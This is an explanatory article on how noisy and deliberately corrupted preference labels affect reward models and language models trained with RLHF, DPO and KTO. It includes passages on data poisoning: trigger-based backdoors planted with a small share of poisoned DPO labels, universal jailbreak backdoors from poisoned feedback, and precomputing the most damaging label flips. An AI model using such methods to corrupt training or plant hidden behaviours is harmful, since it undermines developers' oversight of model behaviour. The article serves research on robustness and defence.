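# Wrong and malicious preference labels: how they affect reward models and the language models trained on them

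## How do human preferences become a model's behaviour?

A preference label records a judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of language models gather these labels in large numbers from hired annotators, users and other language models, and train on them to make a chatbot more helpful, less likely to produce harmful text, or better to read. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some labels are wrong because an annotator misread a question or clicked the wrong button, and someone with access to the data could also enter false labels on purpose. How a wrong label affects the finished model depends on the few steps between labelling and the end of training.

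Preference labels enter training fairly late. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the web, and after this stage it continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the rest of training into instruction tuning (the model imitates example answers), preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Preference fine-tuning deals mostly with style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. It was central when ChatGPT came out and is now one stage among several. The published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, for example, ends with a round of reinforcement learning that mixes checkable problems with reward models for general preferences.

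### One comparison, from prompt to weight update

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the version of the procedure that later work treats as standard. To build InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, they hired about 40 contractors to judge the model's answers. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked four to nine of them. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so about 33,000 prompts produced many times that number of comparisons.

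For example, an annotator might compare two answers to a prompt asking how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A is short and correct, answer B is confident and wrong, and the annotator picks A. Training uses only the prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice, not how much better A was or why.

The next step is to train a reward model on such records. This is usually a language model whose last layer, instead of producing words, produces one number: a score r for a given answer to a given prompt. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at

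P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the scores counts, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players gives an estimate of who will win. Training then adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means making this loss small on average:

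loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, the predicted chance of choosing A is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. The size of the loss's slope, 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, determines how strongly the update pushes the two scores apart. The update is small because the reward model already scores the preferred response higher.

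Now suppose the annotator clicked the wrong button. B becomes the recorded winner, the loss is 1.31, and the update pushes the scores in the opposite direction with strength 0.73, almost three times as hard as the right label would have. With a score gap of 3 instead of 1, it would push about twenty times as hard, because the ratio is e raised to the gap. The more a label disagrees with the current scores, the larger the update, whether the label is a mistake or malicious. A single wrong label among thousands of right ones may still have very little effect, since the right ones keep pushing the scores the other way.

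The last step turns that push on two scores into small changes to the reward model's weights. The same weights produce the score of every other answer, so a label about rice also slightly shifts the scores of answers that nobody has compared. RLHF depends on this spreading because no team of annotators could label everything a chatbot might write, but it also means that a bad label can have effects outside its own pair.

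If 100 annotators judged the rice pair and 73 chose A, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1. The Bradley-Terry model thus treats minority votes as evidence that the two answers are closer in quality, and the gap would be the same whether the other 27 annotators were careless, had different tastes or were lying. Often, though, only one person judges each pair. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, point out that in the Anthropic dataset they used, one annotator both chose each prompt and ranked the two answers.

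### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

The policy, the model whose behaviour the developers want to change, starts as a copy of the instruction-tuned model. In RLHF it receives a prompt and writes a new answer, the reward model scores that answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The usual algorithm in this literature is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so all the scores came from the reward model.

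The reward model's score is an estimate of what people want. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by new labellers. A policy trained to maximise such a score without limit will eventually produce text that reads badly but gets a high score.

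Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Writing π for the policy's probability of an answer y and π₀ for the starting model's, they maximise the average of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β scales the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start loses 0.23 points of reward, and one that has become a thousand times as probable loses 0.69. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

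Under this objective, the optimal policy π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β). If A's reward is 1 higher than B's and β is 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of A over B by about 7.4. If corrupted labels reversed the gap to −1, those odds would instead be divided by 7.4, making them about 55 times lower than with the correct gap. A smaller β makes the difference far larger. Real training does not reach this optimum, so these figures show the direction of the effect better than its size. The KL penalty limits how far a wrong reward can move the policy, but it limits a correct reward in the same way, because it measures only distance from the starting model.

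### DPO, and single ratings

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy also works in reverse. If a policy is optimal for some reward, then that reward must equal β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What is left is a loss that contains no separate reward model. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO):

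loss = −log σ(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B))), where A is the recorded winner.

Training now resembles ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of pairs, and the policy doesn't have to write new answers during the process. Each update is meant to raise the winner's probability and lower the loser's, and the push is stronger when the policy currently ranks the two the wrong way round. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the loser's falling further. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between them.

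A flipped label has much the same effect here as in the reward model. At the start of training, the policy equals the starting model, so both logarithms are zero and a false label pushes exactly as hard as a true one. Once the policy has begun to favour A, the false label pushes harder. The two pushes in the rice example, 0.27 in one direction and 0.73 in the other, add up to 1, as they would at any gap. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) builds on the corresponding fact for DPO. For log-linear policies, a simplified class, flipping a pair changes its contribution to the gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the current weights are, so anyone who holds the data can work out before training which flips would move the gradient most. Large language models are not log-linear, so this is at best an approximation for them.

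Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer rather than a comparison between answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss for such ratings. In its default setting, the loss is 1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a thumbs-up and 1 − σ(β(z − r)) for a thumbs-down, where r is log(π(y)/π₀(y)) and z estimates how far the whole policy has moved from the starting model. The loss curve flattens at both ends, so a rating that sharply contradicts the policy's current probabilities has little effect on training. This filters out some mislabelled examples, and probably some correct but difficult ones.

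### Where a bad label acts

In RLHF, unlike the other route from labels to policy, an attacker's labels reach the policy only through a reward model that scores fresh answers. Rando and Tramèr consider an attacker who is an annotator and can mislabel answers in the reward model's training data, but can neither write nor label the answers that the policy produces later. To corrupt the policy, the reward model has to apply the false judgement to new text, and the policy has to produce enough text of that kind to be rewarded for it. Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model was easy to corrupt and the policy was considerably harder.

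DPO skips the reward model and uses preference data to train the policy itself (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). A false label therefore directly affects the probabilities the policy gives the two texts in the pair. This should make an attacker's work easier, and there is some evidence that it does. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) studies backdoors, which are behaviours planted in training that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. It reports that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough with DPO, compared with at least 4% with PPO-based methods.

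Whether DPO is more vulnerable to attack than RLHF may depend on the attacker's goal. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) compares the two methods theoretically when the attacker wants to move the learner to a particular target policy. Its results suggest that the further this target is from the starting model, the more DPO tends to stay near the starting model under attack, relative to RLHF.

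Both routes are widely used. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO in several controlled comparisons, but many developers still use DPO because it is simple and lets them test new data quickly. Some preference datasets now label answers by which model wrote them. In the data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the winning answers come from a large model and the losing answers from a much smaller one in the same family. A label in such a dataset is wrong when the smaller model wrote the better answer.

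The same method works outside language. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by showing people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asking which showed the better behaviour. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. Each clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps. The loss was the Bradley-Terry loss, modified to assume a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. Christiano and colleagues added this assumption because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the right choice is obvious, whereas the standard formula gives such mistakes a probability near zero. The change also caps the loss from any single wrong label at about 3. Simulated tasks are convenient for studying bad labels because they have a true reward, which lets researchers measure how much wrong labels harm performance.

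In all of these methods, the label records only which answer won, and it can be misleading for three different reasons. Accidental noise occurs when an annotator, through haste, confusion or lack of knowledge, gives a label that departs from the judgement they were supposed to give. Honest disagreement occurs when careful people want different things from an answer, so their labels conflict even though neither is a mistake. Deliberate poisoning occurs when someone, perhaps an annotator, a user or a data supplier, corrupts selected labels to change the trained model.

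## How often are preference labels wrong, and why?

Nobody knows the true error rate of a large preference dataset. Measuring it would require a known right answer for every pair, and many pairs have none. Researchers instead measure how often two annotators choose the same answer, how often annotators agree with the researchers who hired them, or how often a label contradicts a statistical model's prediction. None of these measures separates mistakes from differences of taste.

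### Agreement between people

The oldest figures come from the teams that built the first datasets, who measured how often people agreed on their preferences. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. Their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues later reported about 73% agreement among the labellers for InstructGPT. In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a set of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, and reported average agreement of about 63% between their crowdworkers and their own researchers.

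We can estimate error rates from agreement rates if we assume that every pair has a right answer and that each annotator independently misses it with probability e. Two annotators then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 73% agreement implies that each is wrong about 16% of the time, and 63% agreement implies about 25%. If the researchers were always right, 63% agreement would instead mean that the crowdworkers were wrong 37% of the time. Differences of taste make the true error rate lower than these estimates, while shared mistakes make it higher, because annotators who all choose the same confident but false answer still count as agreeing.

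*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures disagreement in two more recent datasets. It uses the individual annotations, whereas the datasets' makers had published only the combined labels. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, from the chip company NVIDIA, three to five people rated both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs. Agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, in a version that gives large disagreements more weight. On 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

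### What an automatic check flags

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an automatic check to estimate how much label noise five public datasets already contain. Their paper, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, is mainly about SelectiveRM, a way to train reward models on noisy labels.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
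| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The flags come from Cleanlab, an open-source library that implements confident learning. A classifier first predicts each label after training on other parts of the data, so it can't have memorised that label. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the classifier gives to that class among the examples labelled with it. Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for "good" and 0.7 for "bad", and the classifier gives an answer labelled "good" a 0.75 probability of being bad. The answer passes the threshold for "bad" and misses the one for "good", so the basic form of the method flags its label as a likely error.

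Pan and colleagues treat the flags as estimates of noise and conclude that noisy preferences are pervasive whether people or language models do the labelling. Earlier research described in *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) supports the general point. In that research, reward models trained on a preference dataset scored the rejected response above the chosen one in a significant proportion of pairs. The low agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers also makes a substantial error rate in HH-RLHF plausible.

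The two highest figures are hard to accept as error rates. If 47.77% of the labels in SHP (a dataset that infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments) were wrong at random, no model could match more than about 52% of them. Yet *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites a reward model that disagreed with only 26.3% of SHP labels. It also cites AI judges that disagreed with roughly 28% to 30% of HH-RLHF labels. If those labels had random errors at the rate Cleanlab estimated, the judges would have disagreed with at least 39%. A model could beat these limits by learning the annotators' systematic mistakes, but then the mistakes would be predictable, and Cleanlab would be less likely to flag them.

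The format of the data is a more likely explanation. SelectiveRM scores one answer at a time, whereas HH-RLHF records which of two answers won. Gao and colleagues count about 161,000 training pairs in the Anthropic data, and 321,600 is almost exactly twice that, so each pair probably entered the check as two answers, one labeled "good" and one labeled "bad". An excellent answer that narrowly lost would count as bad, and a classifier that scores it alone would reasonably disagree with that label. A classifier that had learned nothing would disagree with about half the labels, which is close to the result for SHP.

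For the other three datasets, which had low flag rates, Pan and colleagues split numerical ratings into high and low, so each answer got its own label. A low flag rate here shows that the ratings are predictable, but not that they are right, since a judge who consistently preferred long answers would be easy to predict. It also doesn't show that people agree. Cleanlab flagged under 4% of HelpSteer, but annotators of its successor, HelpSteer2, disagreed on 24% of pairs.

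### Mistake, taste or no opinion

Reading the pairs is slower than running a classifier, but it's a better test of what a suspect label means. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) had annotators recheck part of HH-RLHF. Some labels were plainly wrong. In one conversation, a user agreed that board games were a good idea for a date and asked for other activities. The response labeled as better kept talking about board games, while the rejected one suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together.

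Such cases made up only 2% of the examples on which the new annotators disagreed with one another. Different thresholds for what counts as good enough accounted for 37%, different criteria for 29% and subjective questions for 28%. New annotators tend to agree with one another when the original label is a plain mistake, so a sample of their disagreements would contain few such mistakes, and the 2% shouldn't be read as the error rate of HH-RLHF.

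Zhang and colleagues reached a similar view after sorting contested pairs by the cause of disagreement, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length and level of detail contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Factual errors or broken output contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Over 75% of disagreements involved factors such as complexity, length or an unclear prompt, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preference. Sorting the causes required judgement, and the researchers agreed with one another only to a kappa of about 0.6.

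Annotators sometimes give a label when they have no opinion, so the label reflects neither a mistake nor a taste. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) call this a "non-attitude", a term from survey research, where people who answered the same political question months apart sometimes gave nearly random replies. When they removed the least consistent annotators from two datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random scatter around a stable average would mostly have cancelled out, so removing it should have changed the results less. But the removed annotators may also have held different values from those who stayed, so some of the shift could be real disagreement.

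Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Overall, the evidence suggests that careless errors account for a minority of disagreements, at least in the datasets researchers have examined by hand. It does not show that labels are reliable when all annotators agree, because a bias they share would not cause disagreement.

### Where the errors come from

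Vague instructions are one cause of wrong labels. An annotator told to pick the more helpful answer may take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or easy to act on. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that asking the same person twice won't reveal the ambiguity, because each annotator can consistently apply a different meaning. A developer who treats the resulting disagreement as a clash of values might build personalised reward models when clearer instructions would have been enough.

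The form can also force labelers to choose between two bad answers. HH-RLHF had no option for "both are bad". Where Yeh and colleagues found that both answers were poor, 39% of the problems came from harmful suggestions in both and 36% from false or irrelevant material in both. In one such pair, both answers helped a user plan a burglary, but a reward model trained on that pair still learns to score one higher than the other.

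An answer's style can mislead annotators in a consistent direction. Hosking and Blunsom (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used language models to write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and found that assertive wording distorted how many factual errors annotators noticed. Earlier research found that annotators on the whole favour longer answers, but Zhang and colleagues show that individuals often disagree about how long an answer should be. An annotator who prefers longer answers may therefore be expressing a legitimate taste, even though the same preference can be a bias in the combined labels.

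Fatigue and low pay are also plausible causes, but there is less evidence for them. Pan and colleagues list tiredness, inattention and lack of expertise as sources of noise but don't measure any of them. Nieman Lab described a freelance journalist who rated chatbot answers in 30-minute blocks, mostly for $17 to $20 an hour. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions reports of over $50 an hour on some ChatGPT projects. Neither figure shows how pay affects error rates. A fair test would give the same pairs of answers to annotators paid at different rates.

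### Contractors who don't do the judging

*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, reports that some annotators used AI instead of judging for themselves, which the rules forbade. The article draws on internal documents and three anonymous contractors who worked on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than 10,000 people. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one contractor admitted to using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter. Mercor, a company that supplies such workers, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

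A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. They weren't sure how much difference this made, since hundreds of others were rating too.

The documents and Mercor's statement support the claims about the ban on AI and the removals, but the sabotage claim rests on one person's word, with no named employer and no labels that anyone could check. If the account is true, at least one paid annotator has tried to corrupt training data. It doesn't show how many others do the same, or whether the bad labels got past quality checks and into a trained model. People with a grievance may also be more willing than others to talk to a reporter.

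If 2% of annotators clicked at random, about 1% of the labels on clear-cut pairs would be wrong, or 2% if those annotators always picked the worse answer. Both rates are small compared with how often careful annotators disagree. Contractors who secretly ask a chatbot could do more harm than random clickers, because many of them may ask the same one and copy its mistakes into a dataset that is supposed to contain independent human judgements.

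### AI judges

Developers also use language models as annotators openly. In figures that Gao and colleagues collected from papers published in 2023 and 2024, AI judges were close to people in accuracy. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, crowdworkers gave the wrong preference 19% to 37% of the time and AI judges 15% to 34%. The judges disagreed with the reference labels 22% of the time on Reddit summaries and about 41% of the time on Meta's data for helpfulness and safety. Today's much stronger models may do better. Every disagreement with a reference label also counts as the judge's error in these figures, even where the human label was wrong.

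AI judges can choose differently depending on which answer comes first, and they can favour long answers that contain invented facts. Yeh and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, compared two subtly different answers several times and chose each about half the time. Repeating the question and swapping the order can expose that kind of inconsistency, but not a factual error that the judge makes every time. When one model labels a whole dataset, it can repeat the same errors throughout, whereas a group of human annotators may make different mistakes.

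### How experiments imitate wrong labels

To measure the effect of wrong labels, researchers need to know which labels are wrong. They usually start with labels they treat as correct, or with a reward model that stands in for true preferences, and then add errors by a fixed rule. Below, r*(A) is the true reward of answer A.

The simplest rule is uniform flips, where each label has the same chance of being wrong, whether the pair is easy or hard. Christiano and colleagues used this rule when they built a 10% chance of a random answer into their loss. That amounts to a 5% flip rate, because a random choice is right half the time.

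Bradley-Terry randomness takes the formula that reward models already assume and adds a temperature γ, which sets how erratic the judge is:

P(A recorded as winner) = σ((r*(A) − r*(B)) / γ).

Such a judge makes more mistakes on pairs with similar rewards. At γ = 1, it picks the worse answer 27% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 5% of the time when they differ by 3. Gao and colleagues use a related rule to imitate an imperfect reward model. They add normally distributed error to the true reward of each answer and record the answer with the higher total as the preferred one.

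Instance-dependent noise is more general. In Pan and colleagues' definition, the probability of a wrong label, ρ(x), can differ for every example x. Bradley-Terry randomness is a special case in which ρ depends only on the difference in reward between the two answers. In real data, ρ might also rise with technical difficulty, prompt ambiguity or answer length.

Under annotator-dependent noise, each annotator k has an error rate e_k. On clear-cut pairs, a careful annotator might have a rate near 0, someone who clicks at random has 0.5, and a saboteur who always picks the worse answer has 1. Simulated annotators can also differ in other ways. B-Pref, a robotics benchmark, includes one that judges only the last part of each clip and one that skips pairs in which both clips are poor. Gao and colleagues considered both behaviors unrealistic for text.

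Systematic bias pushes errors in a predictable direction. To model a liking for length, a researcher can add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A recorded as winner) = σ(r*(A) − r*(B) + b · (length of A − length of B)).

When b is above zero, long answers win more often than they should, and the errors fall mostly on pairs in which the shorter answer is better. Collecting more labels doesn't remove these errors. A majority vote of three annotators who each make independent mistakes on 20% of pairs is wrong on only about 10%. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong on 20%, even though the annotators agree on every pair.

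## What does random label noise do to the trained model?

When labels are wrong at random, a reward model trained on them usually still scores the better answer higher, but by a smaller margin, because the right labels still outnumber the wrong ones. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the exact size of this effect under assumptions that real datasets only partly meet.

### How flips shrink the reward gap

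Suppose judges prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and an unrelated error then flips each label with probability e, the flip rate. A can become the recorded winner in two ways: a judge chose A and the label survived, or a judge chose B and the error flipped it. Together these have probability

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, A wins 74% of the recorded comparisons instead of 90%. The reward model fits these records best with a gap of ln(p′ / (1 − p′)), so the gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A still scores higher. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows why:

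p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

When e is below 0.5, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so p′ stays on the same side of 0.5 as p. When e is exactly 0.5, every pair looks like a tie, and when e is above 0.5, the reward model learns every preference backwards.

Random label flips shrink large reward gaps the most. Even if every judge prefers response A to response B, flipping a fraction e of the labels reduces A's share of recorded wins to 1 − e, so the fitted gap between them can never exceed ln((1 − e)/e).

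| True gap | Fitted gap, 10% flips | Fitted gap, 20% flips | Fitted gap, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 4.00 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

When 20% of labels are flipped at random, a reward gap of 0.5 between two answers shrinks to about 59% of its size, and a gap of 4 shrinks to 33%. This matters if a few answers are far worse than the rest, because the reward model will penalise a disastrous answer only slightly more than a bad one.

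Smaller reward gaps train the policy less strongly to avoid bad answers. With the KL penalty's weight β at 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of A over B by 81 when the gap is 2.20, and by about 8 when it is 1.05. A developer could lower β to strengthen the training again, but that would scale the effect of all gaps equally, so the large ones would still be too small relative to the others.

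### What the derivation assumes

The formula assumes the same flip rate e for every pair. When the rate varies between pairs, which is called instance-dependent noise, each pair's own rate replaces e. Suppose an eighth of the pairs are about tax law and 80% of those are mislabeled, while the labels on all other topics are correct. The overall error rate is only 10%, but a reward model that fits the dataset well will prefer the wrong answer on nearly every tax question.

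There also have to be enough labels for the right ones to outnumber the wrong ones. Flips multiply the distance between p and one half by 1 − 2e, while the random scatter in an observed share falls only with the square root of the number of labels. For close preferences, the same certainty therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, or about 3 times as many at a 20% flip rate, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. With only one label per pair, as in many datasets, the right labels have to outnumber the wrong ones across similar pairs. A large model that trains on the same pairs too many times may instead memorise the individual labels, including the wrong ones.

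Random flips are only guaranteed to preserve the order of answers that judges compared directly. Suppose answer X is 4 points worse than the best answer, and judges compared it only with that answer. Answer Y is 3 points worse than the best, but judges compared the two only through a chain of intermediate answers, each 1 point apart. At a 20% flip rate, X's gap shrinks to 1.32, while Y's three gaps shrink to 0.57 each and add up to 1.71. The reward model now ranks X above Y, although Y is better by 1 point, and more labels on the same pairs won't correct the error. This happens because the Bradley-Terry model requires gaps to add up, and after uniform flips they no longer do. If judges compare all the answers with one another equally often, the fitted order is correct.

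### Language models trained on noisy labels

In 2024 Gao and colleagues measured the effect of random label noise on T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the true preferences. T5-Large wrote eight answers to each prompt, and they grouped these at random into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with error rates from 5% to 50% and trained T5-Large on them with DPO. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a dialogue. They measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model's answer had a higher true score than the starting model's.

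Up to an error rate of about 30%, each additional ten percentage points of label errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time. At 50%, when the labels contained no information, it won less than half the time, so preference training had made it worse.

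The derivation predicts a curve of roughly this shape. Raising the error rate from 0% to 20% roughly triples the number of labels needed, whereas raising it from 40% to 45% quadruples that number. A model trained on more labels than it needs would therefore show little damage at first, then get worse quickly as the error rate rises.

Gao and colleagues also compared uniform flips with Bradley-Terry randomness and with errors from an imperfect reward model. At the same overall error rate, all three did similar harm. A stronger KL penalty generally didn't help and sometimes made results worse.

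Filtering helped with some types of noise but not others. When Gao and colleagues dropped pairs whose true rewards were close, performance improved under Bradley-Terry randomness and reward-model errors, even though the best-performing settings removed over half the data. Filtering didn't help with uniform flips, which are as common on clear-cut pairs as on close ones. The filter used the true rewards, which a developer wouldn't have, so a real filter would probably do worse.

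### Why published noise levels are hard to compare

Some experiments flip a share of the labels, and others replace a share with random ones. Replacing a share q of two-way labels with coin tosses gives a flip rate of only q/2, so the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed amounts to a 5% flip rate. A dataset with "50% random labels" has a 25% flip rate, which is in the range where T5-Large lost little. Flipping 50% of the labels would leave no information in them.

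Added label noise comes on top of errors already in the data. If a dataset starts with an error rate of e₀ and an experimenter independently flips a share e₁ of the labels, the total error rate is e₀ + e₁ − 2e₀e₁, because some flips correct existing errors. For example, flipping 25% of the labels in a dataset with 20% errors raises the error rate to 35%.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model. They trained reward models on graded labels, which record how much better one answer is than another on a seven-level scale with a tie in the middle. Their method learns thresholds that divide the gap between the two answers' rewards into seven ranges, one for each level. To test it, they replaced some of the labels in HelpSteer2 with random draws from the seven levels and trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B. The table below shows results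 on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which measure how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Guessing would score 50%.

| Labels replaced | Winner reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The q/2 rule isn't exact here because the scale allows ties. If a label names a winner, replacing it with a random draw from the seven levels reverses the preference three times in seven, keeps the winner three times in seven and records a tie once in seven. The second column of the table follows from these odds.

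A reward model trained with 25% random labels matched one trained on the original data on RM-Bench, but on RewardBench its share of wrong rankings was 19.6% instead of 15.7%, a quarter more mistakes. Afsharrad and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the two models match. Scores on individual categories are too erratic to show much about which skills suffer most. RewardBench's reasoning score, for example, fell from 80.4% to 61.9% with half the labels randomized, rose to 72.4% with three quarters randomized, and was 66.8% with all of them randomized.

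In a second test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one level. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench average was 84.6%, about the same as with the original labels. A shift of one level can turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but it can't reverse which answer is preferred. The test shows that annotators can misjudge how much better an answer is without doing much harm, but it doesn't test what happens when they pick the wrong answer.

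### More labels still help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested how much it helps to collect more labels when the labels are noisy. They treated the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true ones and used it to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They then trained reward models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on those labels. In the noisy version, they drew each label at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones.

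To test each small reward model, they drew many answers to each new prompt, kept the one that the model scored highest, and looked up its true reward. As they drew more answers, the true reward could rise and then fall, because they began to select answers that the small model had mistakenly scored too high. They recorded the peak true reward, which without noise grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only about 40%.

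The same curve fitted almost as well with noisy labels, explaining 95% to 96% of the variation in the peaks, compared with about 99% for the same models without noise. For the smallest model, log M fitted slightly better than √(log M), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The good fit suggests that extra labels keep helping at a similar, diminishing pace when a third of them are wrong. It doesn't show that noise is harmless, because the curve could have the same shape but be lower. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train a policy, and they used the true reward to find each peak, which a developer couldn't do.

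This kind of noise is also easier to handle than uniform flips. Its errors fall mostly on close pairs, where choosing the wrong response does little harm, and the reward model's loss function already accounts for them. With unlimited labels, the reward model would recover the true gaps, whereas uniform flips at a rate of 33.6% would cap every learned gap at 0.68. In T5-Large the two kinds of noise were about equally harmful, so this advantage may be small in practice.

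### When can a model ignore the noise?

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved a result about how much uniform noise training with DPO and several related losses can tolerate in a simplified setting. Every prompt has one of two possible preferred answers, such as "yes" or "no", and the model represents each prompt as a point on a sphere in d dimensions. Prompts with the same preferred answer cluster around a common direction. Let g be how tightly they cluster and N the number of labels.

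The theorem applies when the flip rate is below one half by a margin of order ((2 + g)/g) · √(log N / N). The share of new pairs that the trained model then ranks wrongly is, with high probability, at most

c · exp(−d g² / (5(2 + g))), where c is a constant.

The flip rate doesn't appear in this bound, so the guarantee is the same for clean and noisy labels as long as the flip rate is below the threshold. That threshold gets closer to 50% as N grows. The bound depends heavily on the amount of clustering. With d at 4,096, as in Llama models, doubling g from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the exponential term from about 0.02 to less than 0.000001.

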